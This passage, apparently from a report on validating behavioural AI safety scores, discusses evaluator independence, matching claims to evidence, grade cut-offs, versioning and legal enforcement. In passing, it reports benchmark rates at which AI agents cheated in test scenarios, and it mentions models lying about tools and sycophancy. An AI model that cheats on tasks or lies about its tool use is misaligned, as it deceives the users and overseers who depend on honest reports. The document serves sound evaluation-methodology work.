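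The assessment with the deepest access also had the heaviest redactions, so the absence of redactions does not by itself show that a review was thorough. METR could tell readers which of its conclusions depended on hidden evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reviewer of a private behavioural test should insist on the same right, and on publication even if the findings are unfavourable. METR states that the early pilot was not built for robust accountability.

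### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the results first

When a review is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewer, so the independence of both the reviewer and the scorer matters. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the evaluation field's independence and the state of its science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

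According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 11-week assessment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. If a scorer also sells private evaluations, as Gray Swan does, a buyer should ask what share of its income comes from companies it ranks and whether any of them could end a contract after a bad result.

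A scorer can leave out a client's weakest models, which makes the client look better without changing any grade. Before testing, the scorer should publish a rule for which models it includes, such as every model above a certain level of use, and it should list any exceptions. An auditor can then check the ranking against the rule.

Showing developers their results before publication helps catch mistakes, but also gives them time to press for changes. Every developer should get the same notice, and the scorer should record what changed afterwards. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but none to their conclusions.

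An auditor can check whether a rater's partners include developers whose models it rates. Nvidia, for example, works with both Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan. Its open model still came near the bottom of Gray Swan's cheating ranking, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. Partners' influence over which harms a test includes would be harder to detect. An auditor could look for it by comparing partners' models with others on an outside test of the same harms. If partners' models did well only on the test the partners helped to design, that would count against the rating.

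In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to combine with deep access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish under these terms.

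A month before those terms were announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who lived with or was dating someone under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Giving up the veto addresses part of this criticism, but an evaluator who needs the company's permission to return still has a reason to avoid offending it.

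In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can so that outsiders rely less on trust. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could check the evaluators' judgement, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment show how difficult publishing the evidence can be. A scorer that tests released models has fewer company secrets to protect, so it has less excuse for withholding its evidence.

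An audit required by law may not be useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of automated hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. For behavioural scores, a law that required only a check of the arithmetic would leave the items, grades and exclusions unexamined.

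The European Union now regulates ESG raters, but not those who score language models. The EU's financial markets authority, ESMA, supervises ESG raters directly under rules that have applied since 2 July 2026, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*. Existing raters, except small ones, had to notify ESMA by 2 August and apply for authorisation or recognition by 2 November, according to the law firm Linklaters. Raters that have given notice appear temporarily in a public register.

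A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) summarises two more detailed regulations that followed on 28 July. One specifies what raters must disclose to the public, to users and to the companies they rate. The other sets out how they must separate rating from their other business. Both apply retroactively from 2 July, according to Linklaters. It is too early to know whether the rules have improved ESG ratings, but a similar rule on separation would be relevant to any scorer that publicly ranks developers and also sells them private evaluations.

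## Matching published claims to the evidence

Most people never read the methods behind a score. They see only a sentence in a headline, a sales page or a tender, which may claim much more than the test supports. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Few customers will understand the phrase that way.

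### Five claims of rising strength

The table goes from the weakest kind of claim to the strongest. Model A and its figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | A supported sentence | An overstated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count on these items on this date | Correct grades, complete records, and the exact model and set-up | "In Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on average." | "GPT-6.2 Astra cheats 0.8% of the time." |
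| A difference between two models | Comparable conditions, and a margin of error for the difference | "Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Grok 4.7 in these scenarios." | "GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Claude Opus 5.5 at ordinary work." |
| A level of a named property | A definition, tasks that cover it, and agreement with other measures of the same property | "Model A refused 93% of harmful requests about the four subjects we tested, and two other refusal tests also rank it highly." | "Model A is 93% safe." |
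| A forecast of behaviour in use | Earlier forecasts by the same method, compared with outcomes and a simple baseline | "We expect more lies about tools than from the last model. Our method got the direction right in 12 of 13 earlier large changes." | "The new model will lie about tools in exactly 198 of every 100,000 replies." |
| Fitness for a purchase, certificate or legal duty | Evidence from the buyer's own setting, a justified pass mark, and a comparison with the alternatives | "Model A stayed within our limit in a trial with our own filters, so we will use it for customer chat until its next update." | "Model A scored 90, so staff may use it for anything." |

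Each claim needs most of the evidence required for the claims above it, except that a score can support a forecast even if nobody knows exactly what property it measures.

Changing "cheated in 0.8% of runs" to "cheats 0.8% of the time" makes a result sound like a forecast. Headline writers like the present tense, so the sentence a scorer expects journalists to copy should use the past tense and include the number of scenarios and the date.

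The US standards agency gives similar advice in its draft guidance on automated tests, which is open to both scorers and buyers. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the agency asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far. Gautam and colleagues went further with SimpleAudit by listing the statements its scores can justify, all of which belong in the first two rows of the table.

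### A worked review of the Safety Index

This review applies the same five claims to the public documentation for the Safety Index.

| Claim | Evidence present | Evidence missing or contrary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model got a certain score at launch | The names of the five evaluations, the way the company ran each kind of model, and a dated record of the results | None in the design | Supported, if the sentence gives the date and set-up |
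| One model refuses better than another | A separate ranking of open-weight models | Contrary for mixed pairs, because only the proprietary model may have had filters | Supported within each group, if the lead is larger than the margin of error |
| A model is safe | A definition, reasons for choosing these harms, and charts of the index against general capability | Contrary: the index leaves out 11 of the 15 example risks in the company's own taxonomy | Not supported, though a claim about refusing these harms may be |
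| A model will refuse well in real use | Requests that use common adversarial techniques | Missing: later outcomes, since the index dates from 1 December | Not supported yet |
| A model suits a particular buyer | A stated aim of helping people choose | Missing: the buyer's filters, users and tolerance for errors | Not supported by the index alone |

The first verdict concerns the score as a published number. Before treating it as a fact about the model, a reader should find out how many requests it is based on, how often the judge makes mistakes and how large the margin of error is. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* presents some of this information conveniently for the same company's capability index. It lists the number of tasks and repeats, the scoring method and the weight for each of the index's nine tests. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, has 132 tasks with three repeats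 each and counts for 15% of the total.

The charts of the index against capability are useful discriminant evidence, since Ren and colleagues found that scores on several older safety tests correlated closely with capability. The refusal chart is best read separately, because refusals and answers to harmless requests could move in opposite directions as capability rises and cancel out in the combined score.

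Some evidence comes from the makers of the original tests. Scale AI describes FORTRESS, the source of one component, as a set of adversarial prompts written by experts. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart and its own grading rubric, and a panel of language models does the grading. The design is careful, but the "-AA" in the component's name marks a version made by Artificial Analysis, so the evidence for FORTRESS applies only to the extent that this version keeps the original prompts, rubrics and judges.

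Results from outside the index also count against a broad claim about refusal. Desai and colleagues found that refusal tests often rank models quite differently, so a model that ranks high in this index may not rank high in another. The company could check this by running a few other refusal tests on the same 56 models and publishing the correlations.

On this evidence, Artificial Analysis could put this note beside each model: "In December 2026, this model refused R% of harmful requests and answered C% of harmless ones about cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. We tested it through its developer's service, with any filters that service uses. The score does not cover deception, privacy or what an agent does with its tools." For an open-weight model, the second sentence would mention the local test without filters. The note would prevent the most likely mistakes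 in reading a score out of 100.

A buyer who cares about the missing areas needs other benchmarks. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, has separate ones for sycophancy and dark patterns, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% and 30.7%. Those scores need their own review, because the evidence for one benchmark in the tracker doesn't validate the others.

### Grades and pass marks

A scorer who turns numbers into grades also claims that the boundary between two grades, called a *cut score*, is meaningful. Even a refusal rate accurate to a tenth of a percentage point does not justify calling 90% "good" and 89% "fair". The *Standards* therefore ask developers to document how they chose each cut score and, where possible, to base it on data about how scores relate to relevant outcomes.

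The industry consortium MLCommons sets most of the boundaries in its safety benchmark, AILuminate, by comparison with other models. It takes the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that score best on the benchmark and combines their results into a "reference model". The last column of the table applies MLCommons' thresholds to an invented reference model that gives violating answers 2% of the time.

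| Grade | Violating answers, compared with the reference | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | Above 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all answers | Below 0.1% |

One advantage of this reference is that it is attainable, since anyone can download the models behind it. But "Good" means about as safe as two small models, which might not be safe enough for a children's app. MLCommons warns that good grades do not mean a system is free of risk.

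A relative grade can also change while the graded system stays the same. A system with a violation rate of 1.8% gets a Good when the reference rate is 2%. If MLCommons rebuilt the reference from better models with a rate of 1%, the same system would get a Fair. If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, no system could get a Very Good, because every system with less than half that rate would be Excellent.

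"Excellent" is an absolute standard, and it is hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three used earlier, showing with 95% confidence that a system's violation rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent answers with no violations.

A system whose true rate is near a grade boundary can get the wrong grade by chance. With the 2% reference, a system with a true rate of 2.8% should be graded Good, but it would have about a one in three chance of being graded Fair on a test with 1,000 independent prompts, and about a one in nine chance with 10,000. Both figures treat the reference rate as known exactly. A scorer should publish the number beside the grade and mark the systems whose margin of error crosses a boundary.

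Letter grades raise a similar problem. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) grades companies from A to F on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0 points and an F none. Readers understand these grades at once, but they also take a D to be a bare pass, and nobody has shown that a company with a D is just safe enough. A scorer who combines several areas into one grade also needs to justify the weights. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes a university project that weights its dimensions equally in the overall grade, which assumes that a point on one matters as much as a point on any other.

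Educational testers often set an absolute pass mark with a method that William Angoff described in 1971. Experts imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass, estimate that candidate's chance of success on each item, and add up the estimates. Experts on cheating by AI agents could similarly estimate how often a barely acceptable agent would cheat in each scenario. The method works less well for requests about nerve agents, because many experts would say that a barely acceptable model would never comply, and no finite test can confirm that a model never will.

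A buyer can often derive a limit from the harm it is prepared to accept:

highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable failures / (conversations × share that are misuse attempts).

If a company handles a million conversations a month and one in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, it faces about 100 attempts a month. If it can accept one success a month, the model may comply with at most 1% of them. A company facing ten times as many attempts would need a limit of 0.1%, so a single pass mark for both would be hard to defend.

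### Ranks, versions and expiry dates

A rank needs a margin of error too. A scorer finds it for one model by counting how many others are significantly better and how many significantly worse. Claude Opus 5.5's published interval corresponds to about 140 independent runs. If every score in the earlier table of nine cheating rates were that precise, Opus 5.5 would differ significantly only from the four models with rates of 14.1% or more. Its rank among the nine could be from first to fifth, so "in the leading group" would describe it more fairly than "joint third".

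Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a close result reasonably well when it launched the second version of its Decision Index, a ranking of what it calls decision models. It named Drex Max v1.1 as the narrow leader with 73 points and added that two other models were within one point. Including the margin of error would have been better still, because readers could then have told whether any model was really ahead.

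The same launch shows why a score needs a version number. The company added three tests that make up 60% of the new index, cut the weight of the When2Call test from 25% to 10%, and dropped WildGuardTest because too many models did well on it. It also changed the main metric to reward models for being confident only when they are right. A model that scored 70 on the old version and 73 on the new one may not have improved. To show how scores on the two versions compare, a scorer can run the same models on both and publish the results side by side.

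MLCommons requires anyone who states a system's overall grade to also give the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, the system tested and the date on which they looked up the result. Gray Swan dates the measurements in its charts, but its suggested citation contains only the company's name, the tracker's name and a web address. Someone who uses that citation in March 2027 could quote a figure from December 2026 without readers noticing.

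A scorer should also say in advance which changes make a score expire.

| What changed | What expires | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model, or its filters | The model's score | A small fixed set of tasks, then the whole test if the results differ |
| The judge | Rates and grades from the old judge | Regrading of stored transcripts, with a human check |
| The tasks or weights | Comparisons with older scores | Both versions of the test on the same models |
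| The style of new models' answers | The judge's known error rates | Human grading of transcripts from the new models |

The last row is easy to forget because neither the test nor the judge has changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* audited judges of harmful answers against 6,642 human-verified labels. The usual ways of validating a judge don't account for differences in how tested models write, how attacks distort their answers, or how ambiguous the scenarios are.

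Developers can change a model without announcing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that scorers can detect when a different model is answering behind the same service by using item response theory, which estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates models. For several of the benchmarks they studied, about ten items chosen to suit the model were enough to estimate the full score at 97–99% lower cost, so a scorer could afford to run such a check every week.

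Scorers should tell users about corrections directly. Gray Swan has a public changelog and a way for readers to report errors. Its 2 December entry lists new results for one model, a change to a credit and updated charts, but a buyer who chose a model in November will probably not reread the changelog. Under the *Standards*, a testing organisation that finds a material error should send a corrected report to everyone it knows who might rely on the old one, label it as corrected, and explain the reason. A scorer with subscribers can email them the corrected report.

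### What a technical manual should contain

Test publishers put the evidence for a test into a technical manual. According to the documentation chapter of the *Standards*, the documentation should be detailed enough for users to decide whether the test suits their purpose and how to interpret its scores, and it should warn against misuses the developer can foresee. Developers must also update the documentation when they change the test substantially.

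Official guidance on AI evaluation covers only part of how to match claims to evidence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the January 2026 draft of NIST AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft is mainly about capabilities, though many of its practices also suit tests of behaviour.

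*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the fullest joint guidance so far from nine countries and the European Union. It is meant for third-party evaluators, but excludes tests of how models tend to behave, tests of refusals and the interpretation of results. Scorers can still use some of its advice, such as measuring the parts of a construct separately and checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

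Put together, these sources and the evidence in earlier sections suggest the following contents for a behavioural score's manual:

- the claims and uses the scorer intends, and the misuses it expects
- the definition of the construct, including what it leaves out
- the exact models, with their versions, filters, tools, standing instructions and test dates
- how the scorer chose, reviewed and excluded tasks, with a random sample of them
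- the number of tasks and runs, and what happened to runs that failed or timed out
- the judge's version, its grading definitions, and its miss and false-alarm rates for each model
- the formula, the weights and the result for each part
- the margin of error, and the kind of repetition it covers
- comparisons with capability, with other tests and with real use, including unfavourable ones
- the reasons for each cut score, and how often chance would put a model in the wrong grade
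- who paid, who helped to choose the tasks, and which developers saw results early
- the version history, the corrections and the rule for expiry

Published results do not always name the models tested. In *HELM Safety*, a project that ran five safety benchmarks on 24 models, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) point out that Britain's AI safety institute had published results for five language models without naming them.

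Common methods of calculating the margin of error do not always distinguish performance on the tested items from performance on all similar items. NIST has proposed statistical models that separate the two, and tested them on results from 22 language models and three capability benchmarks. In many cases, the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Who can hold a scorer to its claims

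No general law obliges a scorer to write such a manual, so enforcement depends on who is using the score and for what.

A paying subscriber can ask for a contract that gives them access to the evidence behind a score. Useful terms include access to the results for each part of the score, notice of any change of judge or test, prompt correction of errors, and the right to send in an independent auditor. Someone who reads a free ranking has no such contract. For most buyers, the contract with the model's developer matters more. It can require the developer to deliver the configuration that the scorer tested and to give notice before changing the model or its filters.

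Governments can use their purchasing power in the same way. NIST reports that its AI centre has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Public buyers may also want tests they can run themselves. *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, an article from Simula, the institute behind SimpleAudit, argues that a tool for public procurement is credible only if none of the tested vendors controls it, and that agencies can't send sensitive policies and transcripts to a commercial platform. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate US draft that helps organisations build tests for their own needs. These measures let agencies rely less on public rankings, though they don't make the rankings more accurate.

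Advertising law covers some claims about scores. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and an advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. Competitors can also sue over false advertising. A developer that cites a high refusal score to advertise "the safest model for your family" could therefore be asked for evidence, as could a scorer that sells subscriptions by promising accurate forecasts.

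The ranking itself is harder to challenge. When the software company ZL Technologies sued the research firm Gartner for ranking it poorly among vendors, a federal court in California treated the ranking as opinion and dismissed the case in 2010. A scorer may have less legal protection if it publishes a specific false number than if it publishes a general judgement, which unfortunately gives scorers a reason to be vague.

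Scorers can use trademark law to control how developers quote grades. MLCommons owns the AILuminate trademark and requires anyone who uses the name to follow its rules for quoting grades. It can act against a developer that omits the version number or exaggerates a grade, but these rules do not address mistakes in the grade itself.

Laws on frontier AI mostly place duties on developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might use behavioural scores as evidence, and would then have to judge whether they are good enough. But the audit requirement does not cover a company that only ranks other companies' models.

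### Validation when models last only months

A scorer could object that gathering this evidence takes longer than a model stays on the market. Large companies might manage it, but a two-person university group would have to stop publishing scores, leaving the public with the developers' own figures.

The objection is right about the strongest claims, because nobody can follow a model's behaviour in use for a year and publish the result while the model is still new. It has much less force against weaker claims. To report a count, a small group mainly has to show that its grades are right. If two people each grade 300 transcripts at ten minutes per transcript, the work takes 100 hours in total, which is substantial but feasible. The group can leave out any forecast and invite others to test whether its score predicts anything.

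The more that depends on a score, the more evidence it should have. A blog post comparing three chatbots needs only checked grades, a margin of error and a modest headline. A public ranking that thousands of buyers consult also needs error rates for each model and a comparison with other tests. If a score determines who gets a certificate or meets a legal duty, the scorer should have evidence from real use, a justified pass mark and an outside audit. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks the US standards agency to address certification separately, because insurers, regulators and other readers without technical training increasingly rely on such results.

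The scorer can also reuse the definition, task blueprint and grading rules from one model to the next. For each new model, the scorer can grade perhaps 50 new transcripts by hand to check whether the judge still works, which would take the same two people about 17 hours. Small scorers could reduce the work further by pooling transcripts that people have already graded. The ten-item checks can reduce it even more, but they only estimate the full test's result, so they can't make up for a badly chosen test.

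Evidence about forecasts accumulates in the same way. OpenAI's simulations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes over three releases. If the 13 cases are treated as independent, the method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%. If it kept the same record for six more releases, bringing the total to 36 of 39 correct, the range would narrow to about 80% to 97%, even if nobody still used the models in the first study.
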